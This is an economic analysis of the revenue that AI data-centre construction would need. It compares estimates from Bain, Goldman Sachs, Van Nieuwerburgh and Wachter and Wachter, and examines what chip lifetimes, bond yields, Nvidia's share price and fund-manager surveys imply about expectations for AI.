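The price the owner has to charge also depends on utilisation, the share of the campus's capacity that customers pay for. At $8.9 billion a year, the whole campus costs about $1.0 million an hour. Idle chips go out of date as fast as busy ones, so if customers pay for only 60% of the capacity, the owner has to set prices that would bring in about $1.7 million an hour at full use.

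The final customers must pay more than the owner's break-even revenue, because a lab that rents the campus also has to pay its researchers and salespeople. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, customers would have to spend about $15.4 billion a year to support this one campus.

### From one campus to the whole United States

In a September 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that companies will complete 183 GW of new US capacity by 2032. About 57 GW is installed now, according to CNA. Spending from 2025 to 2032 would total about $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of US economic output a year. At $41 billion each, 183 one-gigawatt campuses would cost $7.5 trillion, but the $10.3 trillion also includes early spending on campuses that will open after 2032.

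CNA reports that AI companies would need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the expected return. An October update lowered this to $3.55 trillion, based on 188 GW of capacity and nearly $9 trillion of spending. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), the new figure assumes that investors require a 10% return before any borrowing, equipment lasts six years, and AI companies have half their revenue left after running costs.

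The formula for a single campus gives nearly the same result. If two thirds of the $9 trillion buys equipment that lasts six years and the rest buys assets that last 20, the yearly charge at 10% is about $1.73 trillion. Only half of revenue is available to pay this charge, so revenue has to be about $3.5 trillion a year.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. EconoTimes reports that the requirement rises to $5.38 trillion if companies have only a third of revenue left, and to $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years. If both happened, it would be about $8.6 trillion, or 7% of last year's world output. The $3.55 trillion is the revenue the capacity would need once it is fully in use. It is not a forecast of sales in 2032, because a campus that opened in December 2032 would have hardly any sales that year.

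The same revenue is easy to count twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $58 of that to a cloud company for computing, the AI industry has earned $100 from outside customers, not $158. Nvidia's sales do not count either, because they are part of the cost that the revenue has to cover.

Anthropic's results suggest that the 50% margin is reasonable for a successful lab. In the third quarter, it had about $9.3 billion, or 55% of revenue, left after paying all its costs except computing and infrastructure. That money would have to cover its suppliers' electricity and staff. The assumption is probably too generous for OpenAI, whose operating loss was larger than its revenue.

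Competition could also push margins down. In *bubbel trubbel*, an interview with Krugman (2026), the economist Jason Furman says that Google was able to win 90% of the search market because everyone wanted the same product, whereas people can easily switch between AI models. He says that if a customer complains to Claude about the cost, Claude will suggest ChatGPT and explain how to switch.

Revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year for six years to reach $3.7 trillion in 2032, from about $100 billion today. The $100 billion covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it leaves out what Google, Meta and others already earn from AI. But it includes revenue from data centres that were running before this construction began, which have their own costs to recover.

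Both labs are growing much faster than 80% a year. If their combined revenue tripled in 2027 and doubled in 2028, it would have to grow by only about 58% a year after that. But 58% growth from $600 billion still means adding $350 billion of sales in a single year.

### Why other estimates differ

In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute study, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) put worldwide spending at $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. They started from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing, and added the cost of the buildings and power the chips would need. They describe their figures as scenarios rather than forecasts, and do not assess whether customers will want the capacity.

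Bain used a much simpler method. In 2025 it expected companies to spend $500 billion a year on data centres by 2030 and estimated that they would need $2 trillion of new revenue to fund this, according to Dataquest's *AI demand could push data centre spend to USD 500 billion* (2025). Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the shortfall at $800 billion a year, even after counting the money that AI would save its users. A year later Bain raised the requirement to $6 trillion by 2031 because it now expected spending of $1.5 trillion a year, according to Rediff's *Bain Report* (2026).

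In both years, the required revenue is four times the capital spending. Bain's requirement therefore tripled because planned spending tripled, not because of new evidence that customers would pay more. InfoCom's *Η Bain εκτιμά ότι οι υποδομές AI απαιτούν αγορά σχεδόν 6 τρισ* (2026) reports that Bain considers a 25% ratio of capital spending to revenue ambitious but reasonable, given the trends at cloud companies. If the industry could sustain a ratio of 40%, it would need only $3.75 trillion in revenue.

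The last column of the table applies the October assumptions (a 10% return, a six-year equipment life and a 50% margin) to each spending total, with the added assumption that buildings and power infrastructure last 20 years.

| Estimate | Area | Spending | Yearly revenue needed, as published | With the October assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2025 | World | $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion | No total to convert |
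| Bain, 2026 | World | $5–6.5 trillion by 2030, then up to $1.5 trillion a year | $6 trillion | $1.9–2.5 trillion for the spending to 2030 |
| Lee and Greenbaum | World | $7.6 trillion, 2026–2031 | None given | $2.9 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | US | $10.3 trillion, 2025–2032 | $3.7 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October | US | Nearly $9 trillion, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

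Bain's $6 trillion is the largest requirement, mainly because of its method. Adding $1.5 trillion of spending in 2031 to its highest total for 2030 would raise the figure in the last column only to about $3.1 trillion. The 25% ratio gives the revenue that would let the industry keep spending at that rate, whereas the formula gives the revenue that would pay for what it has already built. Bain's method suits a company that must keep expanding to compete, but the formula is better for judging whether a particular data centre was a mistake.

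The remaining estimates differ more on where the money would be spent than on how much. At the price and power use per processor that Lee and Greenbaum assume, the chip spending in their estimate would buy about 63 million processors, which would draw about 230 GW including cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW for the US alone would be 80% of that.

All of these totals are unstable. Van Nieuwerburgh's first draft, from March 2026, gave totals of 200 GW and $8.2 trillion in spending. The spending estimate rose by $2.1 trillion over the next six months, then fell by more than $1 trillion the following month.

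### Who would pay

Bain has also estimated where the $6 trillion might come from. According to Rediff, consumer subscriptions and advertising might bring in $200–400 billion, and business uses such as coding and customer service $1–1.4 trillion. Even at the top of both ranges, another $4.2 trillion would be needed. Quinn (2026) argues in Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI will therefore have to create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity.

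Bain's suggestions for filling the gap include up to about $200 billion from search and advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines, and $900 billion from AI in manufacturing and engineering. According to InfoCom, the $900 billion figure is based on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of research, development and production by 10% in industries such as cars, electronics and defence. The three sources total $1.5 trillion, so the remaining $2.7 trillion, nearly half of the whole requirement, would have to come from new products such as AI-designed drugs and materials.

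David Crawford, who led Bain's report, says that funding the construction sustainably would require AI to add about one percentage point to annual world growth (Rai, *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*). After five years of this extra growth, yearly world output would be $6 trillion to $7 trillion higher. AI companies would have to collect most of that gain or take sales from other businesses.

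*Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes this as a choice between sharing in economic growth and capturing money that now goes to wages. The essay uses three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, in which AI adds $540 billion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion to US output in 2030. On the path to $3.7 trillion in 2032, AI revenue would pass $1.1 trillion in 2030, which is twice the entire gain in the modest scenario and about 40% of the gain in the middle one.

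In the modest scenario, even if AI companies captured the whole gain, they would still be about $560 billion short. They could cover this by taking over work worth 3.5% of the $16 trillion that the US spends on labour each year. Customers abroad would provide some of the revenue, so less would have to come from the US economy. But a forecast that AI will mostly help people do their existing jobs, with small gains in output, is hard to reconcile with the revenue that this spending needs.

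### Capacity that nobody builds

Many announced data centres will probably never be built, so companies will not need to earn a return on them. Developers often submit several requests for the same project to see which site gets power first, according to McKinsey research described in ITPro's *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that planned capacity in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeds the peak demand their grids can support, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports.

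Local opposition is another obstacle. Rai reports that it blocked or delayed $68 billion of US projects in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about a fifth of average quarterly spending in Van Nieuwerburgh's September scenario.

The 188 GW in the October update already allows for cancellations and smaller projects, but it still looks high compared with other forecasts. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. In McKinsey's model, US data centres need 121 GW in total by 2030, about 64 GW more than is installed now, and growth slows afterwards.

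If companies built only half of the 183 GW, the revenue needed would fall by about half, to $1.85 trillion. Revenue would still have to grow by about 63% a year, because halving a target six years away lowers the required growth rate only modestly.

Delays are worse than cancellations for the owner. If equipment with a five-year life sits idle for a year waiting for electricity, it has to earn $9.1 billion a year for four years instead of $7.0 billion a year for five.

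### AI revenue inside older businesses

Comparisons with the labs' revenue leave out the money that companies make by using AI to improve what they already sell. Activant Capital, a venture capital firm with an interest in the boom, argues that Google and Meta are finding extra revenue almost immediately by using AI in products with billions of users. If a company with $200 billion in annual advertising sales used AI to raise them by 10%, it would gain $20 billion a year that does not appear in figures for chatbot subscriptions. If selling the extra advertisements added almost no other costs, that revenue would cover two of the campuses in the worked example.

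This is a good reason to think the industry is closer to breaking even than the labs' accounts imply. But some of the extra sales come from competitors, and sales that one company takes from another do not help to pay for both companies' data centres. Some spending is also defensive. Google may have to build AI into its search engine just to keep customers from leaving for ChatGPT. That can be a sensible investment even if total advertising sales do not rise.

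The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites estimates that the five hyperscalers will generate $5.5 trillion of operating cash flow over five years from older businesses such as software, advertising and cloud storage. This cash makes the companies less likely to go bankrupt, but it does not make a data centre profitable. A company that spends $41 billion of advertising profits on a campus and gets back $20 billion has still lost $21 billion.

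### How long the chips last

Hyperscalers assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years, which Kshirsagar considers questionable. Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected life. Spreading $28 billion of equipment over six years gives a charge of $4.7 billion a year, while spreading it over three gives $9.3 billion, so assuming a longer life raises the profits a company reports now. If the company assumes six years but the equipment turns out to be worthless after three, it has to record the remaining $14 billion as a loss then.

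A chip that still works may not be worth running. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, and if the new chips do much more work per dollar, customers will pay less to rent the old ones. But Lee and Greenbaum find that Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips still rent for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Owners can move them from training the best models to easier work, such as answering simple questions or generating training data.

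Those rents may be high only because chips are scarce. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* estimates that supply will catch up with demand around 2028, after which rents for older chips will fall towards their operating cost. Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly warns that prices during today's shortage cannot show what prices will be once the data centres now under construction open. So the rents are good evidence that chips bought a few years ago have lasted, but weak evidence of how long chips bought in 2026 will last.

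Falling rents also mean that more of the revenue has to come early. If the rent for the equipment in the worked example falls by 20% a year, the equipment has to earn $10.1 billion in its first year to make up for earning only $4.1 billion in its fifth. A campus that opens in 2028, just as the shortage ends, may never have the high early revenue that its owner was counting on.

A shortage of electricity has the opposite effect from a shortage of chips. If an owner can't get more power, each old chip uses electricity that could run a more efficient new one, so scrapping the old chip early may be profitable. The same chip could therefore stay in use for six years on a campus with spare power but only four on one without it.

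Depreciation figures can understate how much a shorter chip life would add to total spending. In Lee and Greenbaum's scenarios, yearly depreciation on chips in 2031 is $850 billion if they last six years and $1,045 billion, or 23% more, if they last three. But both figures assume the same purchases. With a three-year life, the chips bought from 2026 to 2028, which cost nearly $2 trillion, would no longer be in use by the end of 2031. Companies would have to replace them to keep the same capacity, and customers would have to pay for the replacements.

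Cheaper chips could lower the revenue requirement for new campuses. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre processors at about 75%, so a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $20,000. If $20 billion of a campus's equipment halved in price, a new campus would need about $2.5 billion less revenue a year. Owners who had paid the old price would have to compete with the new campus, but their own revenue requirement would not fall.

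## Inferring expectations from investment, interest rates and share prices

Companies that build data centres presumably expect customers to pay for them. Economists can estimate how much revenue a company expects by assuming that it acts sensibly and working out which beliefs would justify its decision. If a firm pays $100 for a machine that lasts a year, and could have earned 10% elsewhere, it presumably expects the machine to bring in at least $110. The same reasoning applies to people who lend at a low interest rate or pay a high price for a share.

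Attempts to infer expectations from investment can easily solve for the wrong quantity. In 2025, for example, the investment firm PIMCO calculated the revenue that $200 billion of spending on servers was meant to generate. At $350,000 each, the money buys about 570,000 servers. If each server produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and is busy half the time, they can serve about 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 a month each, these users would pay $1.2 trillion a year.

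PIMCO's figure is what the servers could earn if paying customers used all their capacity. Their owners need not expect that much. In the previous section's campus example, $28 billion of equipment needed about $15.4 billion a year from final customers. At the same ratio, $200 billion of servers would need about $110 billion a year, less than a tenth of PIMCO's figure.

### What the hyperscalers' spending implies

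In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the capital spending of the five hyperscalers. It was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026 they use forecasts, mostly from the companies themselves, that total $755 billion. For 2027 they estimate $1,090 billion themselves, because no company had given formal guidance.

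Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's yearly output is:

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

Y is output, K is the sector's capital (such as servers and buildings), z is its productivity, and α is capital's share of output, set at one third.

A sensible firm keeps adding capital until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Holding a dollar of capital for a year costs r + δ, where r is the return that investors require and δ is the share of the capital that wears out or goes out of date. For the AI sector, Wachter and Wachter set r at 15% and δ at 25%, so the last dollar has to produce 40 cents a year:

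α × (z / K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

If r and δ don't change, z/K can't change either, so firms whose productivity rises 2.7-fold will want 2.7 times as much capital. Cheaper finance has a much smaller effect. If r fell from 15% to 12%, firms would want about 12% more capital.

This lets an economist work backwards from investment to productivity. Call the jump in productivity J (Wachter and Wachter write it as e^ξ, where ξ is its logarithm). They assume that the jump happened just before 2024, that firms bought all the extra capital they wanted in the first year, and that for the next three years they only replaced what wore out. Total investment over the four years, I, is then:

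I = K₀ × [δ + (J − 1) + 3δJ]

K₀ is the capital that firms had before the jump. The three terms in the brackets are the first year's replacements, the extra capital and the later replacements. Solving for J gives:

J = (I / K₀ + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

Investment totals $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced the quarter of the capital that wore out that year, which makes K₀ $620 billion. The jump is then (3.95 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7. If the jump is smaller, the investment loses money. Firms that expect to earn more than the required return must expect a larger jump.

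On these assumptions, the AI sector's output rises from about $740 billion a year to $2.0 trillion. For comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The model's "AI sector" is much broader than the labs and includes everything the hyperscalers' capital produces, even Amazon's deliveries. But if managers are acting sensibly, they must still expect about $1.3 trillion a year in extra output from somewhere in this sector.

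The estimated jump of 2.7 falls to 2.2 if AI capital loses 15% of its value each year instead of 25%, and to 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matches 2026. The assumed timing is also unrealistic, because most of the spending comes at the end of the period, not at the start. Wachter and Wachter point out that correcting this would raise the estimate, since newer equipment needs less replacement by 2027. Some of the spending may be preparation for breakthroughs that haven't happened yet, in which case the jump so far is smaller.

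### The scenarios to 2030

The spending up to 2027 is evidence for only one jump. Wachter and Wachter assume, rather than infer from investment, a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and because forecasts of AI differ widely.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI productivity compared with before 2024 | AI share of output | Addition to GDP |
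|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58.2% |

The probability-weighted average addition to GDP is about 26%. A reader who doubts the 50% figure can use only the first row, which depends mainly on the spending.

The paper's abstract gives growth of 58 percentage points by 2030 in the singularity scenario, while its introduction gives about 40. The 58 is the gain once firms have installed all the capital they want. That would take until well after 2030 if firms close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume when they plot the path year by year. They do not explain the 40, but on that slower path the model's gain in 2030 works out at about 39%. The lower figure is the better one for an investor who cares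 about the end of the decade.

Even the singularity scenario is more modest than some lab leaders' forecasts. Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. The AI sector would need roughly three further jumps to produce that much. The hyperscalers' managers can therefore justify their spending to 2027 without believing Amodei's forecast.

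Companies would need to expect more of AI to justify their longer-term plans. The 183 GW of new US capacity in Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast would cost about $7.5 trillion. That is more than the $4.7 trillion of AI capital that firms want in the model's transformative scenario, but less than the $12.8 trillion they want in its singularity scenario. Companies that build all 183 GW will be acting as if at least one more jump is coming.

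### Growth and returns after 2030

For later years, Wachter and Wachter infer the yearly chance of another jump from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield (yearly dividends divided by price) was 1.06%. They assume that investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, which is the 2.7% on 30-year inflation-linked government bonds plus 5% for taking risk. In the price formula from the first section, expected growth equals the required return minus the dividend yield, or about 7% a year. Each jump adds 169% to productivity, so a yearly chance p produces average growth of 1.69 × p, and 7% growth requires a p of about 4%.

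This is the weakest step in the paper. The 7% comes from the whole S&P 500, but Wachter and Wachter treat it as the growth rate of the AI sector. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks came to 1.5% of the market's value each year, the implied growth would be about 5% and the yearly chance about 3%.

With a 4% chance of a jump each year, there is a 44% chance of none in the twenty years after 2030, so a few very large outcomes pull up the average. In the moderate scenario, AI adds 30% to GDP by 2050 on average, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 5% to 58%. The 7% long-term annual growth rate in the abstract is for the AI sector. The whole economy would approach that rate only as AI came to produce nearly everything.

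The possibility of such jumps also changes the returns that investors demand. People save less when they expect to be richer, which pushes interest rates up, but they save more when they are unsure how rich they will be, which pushes rates down. Shares do best when a jump arrives, but everyone is richer then and an extra dollar matters less. Investors therefore want a higher equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe debt.

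In the abstract, the safe interest rate rises by half a percentage point and the equity premium by three points. Both figures are for an economy in which AI already produces almost everything and people have a risk aversion of 3 (a standard measure of how much they dislike uncertainty). In the moderate scenario, with the same risk aversion, the safe rate rises by only 0.18 points and the equity premium by 0.03.

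These results also complicate the 4% estimate, which assumes that investors require an 8% return on shares. If they already required three percentage points more, the same share prices would imply growth of nearly 10% a year and a yearly chance of almost 6%.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu starts from tasks instead of spending, multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. In an essay for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% over ten years and the saving at about 14%. These figures imply that AI will raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital, by about 0.66% over the decade. Lichtenberg (2026) reports Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55% in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

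The results depend heavily on the inputs. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those in Anthropic's study of January 2026. Both start with tasks that account for nearly a fifth of wages. Acemoglu keeps only about a quarter of these, the ones he expects AI to do cheaply enough to be worth automating within ten years. Anthropic keeps them all, arguing that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is worth the cost. Acemoglu bases his estimate of the savings on experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic bases its estimate on conversations with Claude in late 2025, which suggest that people worked 9 to 12 times as fast.

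Anthropic estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, or by 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. Even the lowest figure implies as much growth in one year as Acemoglu expects from AI in ten. Anthropic's estimate may be too high, because the company has an interest in a high number and people choose to use Claude where it helps most. But Acemoglu relies on experiments with models from 2022, which are a poor guide to a decade in which models improve. Economists also disagree about the share of work that AI could affect. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework, estimates that AI could automate at least half of the activities in 42% of current jobs.

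Wachter and Wachter describe even their moderate scenario as an order of magnitude above such task-based estimates. Part of that gap arises because their 5.4% is an increase in GDP, which includes the output of all the new data centres, whereas Acemoglu's 0.66% leaves out the effect of extra capital. If capital stayed fixed, a 2.7-fold jump in z would raise the AI sector's output by 93%. The sector was 3.1% of the economy before the jump, so the whole economy would gain about 2.9%. With the effect of extra capital excluded from both, the investment-based estimate is a little over four times Acemoglu's.

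The rest of the gap arises because the two methods measure different things. Acemoglu estimates what AI will do for the people who use it, while Wachter and Wachter estimate what managers must believe it will do. Both estimates could be right, in which case the hyperscalers have built far too much.

### The interest-rate argument

Bond prices offer a way to check what investors believe about AI without relying on the companies building it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon has little reason to save. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be then. If they expect AI to kill everyone, savings are worth nothing. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract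 savers.

The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and "explosive" growth of 30% a year gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5% risk adds about five percentage points to the rate.

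Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the later paper they also tested whether growth and real rates move together. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from 89 countries gave a similar result. But none of these countries has ever grown by anywhere near 30% a year, so the test covers only a small part of the relevant range of growth rates.

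Low rates are also weaker evidence than the 31% figure suggests, because few investors are certain about AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, money will be almost worthless to its owner because AI has either made everyone rich or killed them. Investors should then pay 10% less for the bond, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 points a year. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.3 points. The 2.7% yield in May 2026 is hard to reconcile with near-certainty of a transformation, but no one knows the normal level of real rates precisely enough to rule out a 10% chance.

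Chow and colleagues discuss several exceptions to their argument. Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more as a precaution. Extra money could also stay valuable however rich people become, if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying or if people care mainly about having more than their neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more broadly that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, presents an economic model in which rates rise for another reason, as households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives.

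### How bond yields move when labs release models

If the argument is right, real interest rates should rise when news makes fast AI progress look more likely. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the opposite. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The first version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell on average.

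Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news from bad. The median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 of the releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell by a large and statistically significant amount only around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress, and they did not rise around the other 13. Those 13 may not have been real disappointments, however, because the probability of human-level AI by 2040, on a separate Metaculus question, rose slightly around them on average.

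To see whether chance could explain the falls, the researchers replaced the real dates with random dates from the same years and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each good-news release, a fall as large as the real one would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days, the figure was 4%. A stricter test, which allows for labs reacting to one another's releases, raised these figures to 3% and 12%.

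The result is therefore fairly strong for the shorter window and shaky for the longer one. Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, when a typical trading day fell within about four of the longer windows, so it is hard to tell which release moved the market.

Taken literally, the standard theory implies that each release lowered investors' forecasts of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release could have reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both explanations are hard to believe, because most of these releases made forecasters expect AI sooner.

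Economists have suggested other explanations. Maresca argues that AI may enrich people who own shares while making people who buy safe bonds and worry about their wages poorer. Caballero argues that the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them and so push interest rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean investors have become more pessimistic about growth. They suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer.

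Wachter and Wachter estimate how large this last effect could be. If AI raised growth by two percentage points a year for 30 years, US government debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to about 65%, all else equal. The lower risk of default could then offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in interest rates. But if a lower risk of default explained the falls around model releases, the cost of insuring US government debt against default should have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

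Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary. That would fit explanations that depend on who gets the profits, because a free model spreads its benefits more widely.

Bond investors therefore seem to take AI seriously, but nobody can yet infer a growth forecast from a change in yields. PIMCO thinks AI may lower real interest rates over the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run. If so, investors may expect a lot from AI even when real rates are low, and a rise in rates would not prove that they do.

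### What Nvidia's share price implies

Shares are a more direct bet on profits. Nvidia trades at 9.8 times its forecast earnings for the coming year, down from 25 times in January 2026. If a company pays out everything it earns, the price formula can be rearranged to give:

growth = required return − 1 / multiple

If investors require a 10% annual return, January's multiple implied that earnings would grow by 6% a year forever, whereas today's implies that they will shrink by 0.2% a year.

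Constant growth is a poor description of a company whose sales depend on a construction boom. It may be more realistic to suppose that Nvidia earns what analysts forecast in the coming year, that its earnings then change once, to a fraction f of that level, and that they grow by 4% a year afterwards. If M is the multiple and r the required return:

M × (1 + r) = 1 + f / (r − 0.04)

With M at 9.8 and a required return r of 10%, f is 0.59, so today's price implies a 41% fall in earnings. On the same assumptions, the price in January implied a 59% rise. The table shows what today's price implies at other required returns.

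| Required return | Constant growth for ever | One-off change in earnings, then 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | −1.2% a year | −52% |
| 10% | −0.2% a year | −41% |
| 12% | 1.8% a year | −20% |
| 15% | 4.8% a year | +13% |

Investors who require a 9% return would pay so little only if they expected a slump. Investors who require 15%, the return that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI capital, could pay the same price while expecting modest growth. We can't tell from the price alone which kind of investor is setting it. The result also depends on how much cash Nvidia can pay out. If it has to reinvest a fifth of its earnings, the implied fall at a 10% required return is 25% instead of 41%.

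Nvidia's earnings could slump even if AI did not disappoint its users. Hyperscalers could stop expanding once they had enough data centres, or rival chipmakers could force Nvidia to cut its prices. Lower chip prices would make AI cheaper to provide, and the labs might earn more. Nvidia's low multiple is therefore evidence that investors doubt the chip boom will last, but much weaker evidence about how useful AI will be.

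### Other reasons to spend

All of these calculations assume that people act on reasonable beliefs about profits. The most obvious alternative for the hyperscalers is that they may be investing because they fear losing a race. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies competing for a winner-take-all market can together invest more than the market is worth. To check for this, they repeat their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity jumps are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, which they conclude are high even for individual companies.

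This check does not remove the problem. If five companies of equal size each expected to take over the whole market, each would plan to become five times as large, even if none of them thought the market would grow. At most one of them could be right, but five times the investment would look like an expectation of a fivefold jump in productivity, even if none of the companies believed anything remarkable about AI.

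Managers' incentives and preferences can also lead them to invest more or less than their beliefs justify. Suppose a $10 billion project has a 30% chance of being worth $25 billion and is otherwise worthless. Shareholders would lose $2.5 billion on average. A manager may still approve it if they would get a large bonus for success and keep their job after a failure that every competitor shared. Wachter and Wachter note that some managers are instead too cautious or prefer a quiet life, and such managers would invest too little.

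Shared optimism is harder to detect because the managers' beliefs are sincere. In that case the 2.7 accurately measures what they expect, but the expectation is wrong. Agreement among the five companies is little reassurance, since their managers see the same benchmark results and hear the same forecasts from the labs.

How much to correct for these motives is a matter of judgement. If these motives account for half of the spending above the 2022 level, I falls from $2,452 billion to about $1,540 billion, and the implied jump falls from 2.7 to 1.8. The addition to GDP in the moderate scenario then falls from about 5% to under 3%. With capital held fixed, the gain is about 1.6%, still more than twice Acemoglu's 0.66%.

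## Reading surveys of investors and the public

In surveys, people state what they expect, so readers don't have to infer their beliefs from spending or prices. But the results depend heavily on who answers, the exact question and the answer choices. In November 2025, 53% of fund managers in one survey said AI stocks were in a bubble, while only 7% of investors in another chose an answer that called AI a bubble. Readers can also check whether professional investors' holdings match their answers.

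### Bank of America's fund managers

Bank of America surveys fund managers around the world every month. The table compares three editions. The November 2025 figures come from Asianet Newsable, the February 2026 figures from Futurism (2026) and Liberal.gr's *BofA*, and the November 2026 figures from Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026) and Globes.

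| | November 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 172 | 162 | 169 |
| Assets they manage | $475 billion | $440 billion | $461 billion |
| An AI bubble is the biggest risk | 45% | 25% | 34% |
| Firms are overinvesting (net) | "A majority" | 35% | 38% |
| Firms should raise capital spending | 29% | 20% | 16% |

These managers control only a small part of the market. Their $461 billion is less than 2% of the $27 trillion that AI-linked shares have gained since ChatGPT's launch.

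The share of managers naming an AI bubble is a poor measure of how much they fear one. Managers pick one "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, so the share falls when another worry becomes more pressing. Kommersant's *Bank of America* reports that a disorderly rise in bond yields came first in September and October 2026, with 31–33% of answers. In November only 13% chose it, and the share choosing an AI bubble rose from 23% to 34%. Some of the managers who chose an AI bubble in November may have become less worried about bonds without becoming more worried about AI.

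The answers also depend on the list of options. In November 2026, 34% of managers chose an AI bubble and another 31% chose a "credit event" at the hyperscalers, meaning trouble with their debts, so 65% named a risk tied to AI. The share choosing a bubble had fallen from 45% in 2025, but that doesn't mean managers had become less worried about AI.

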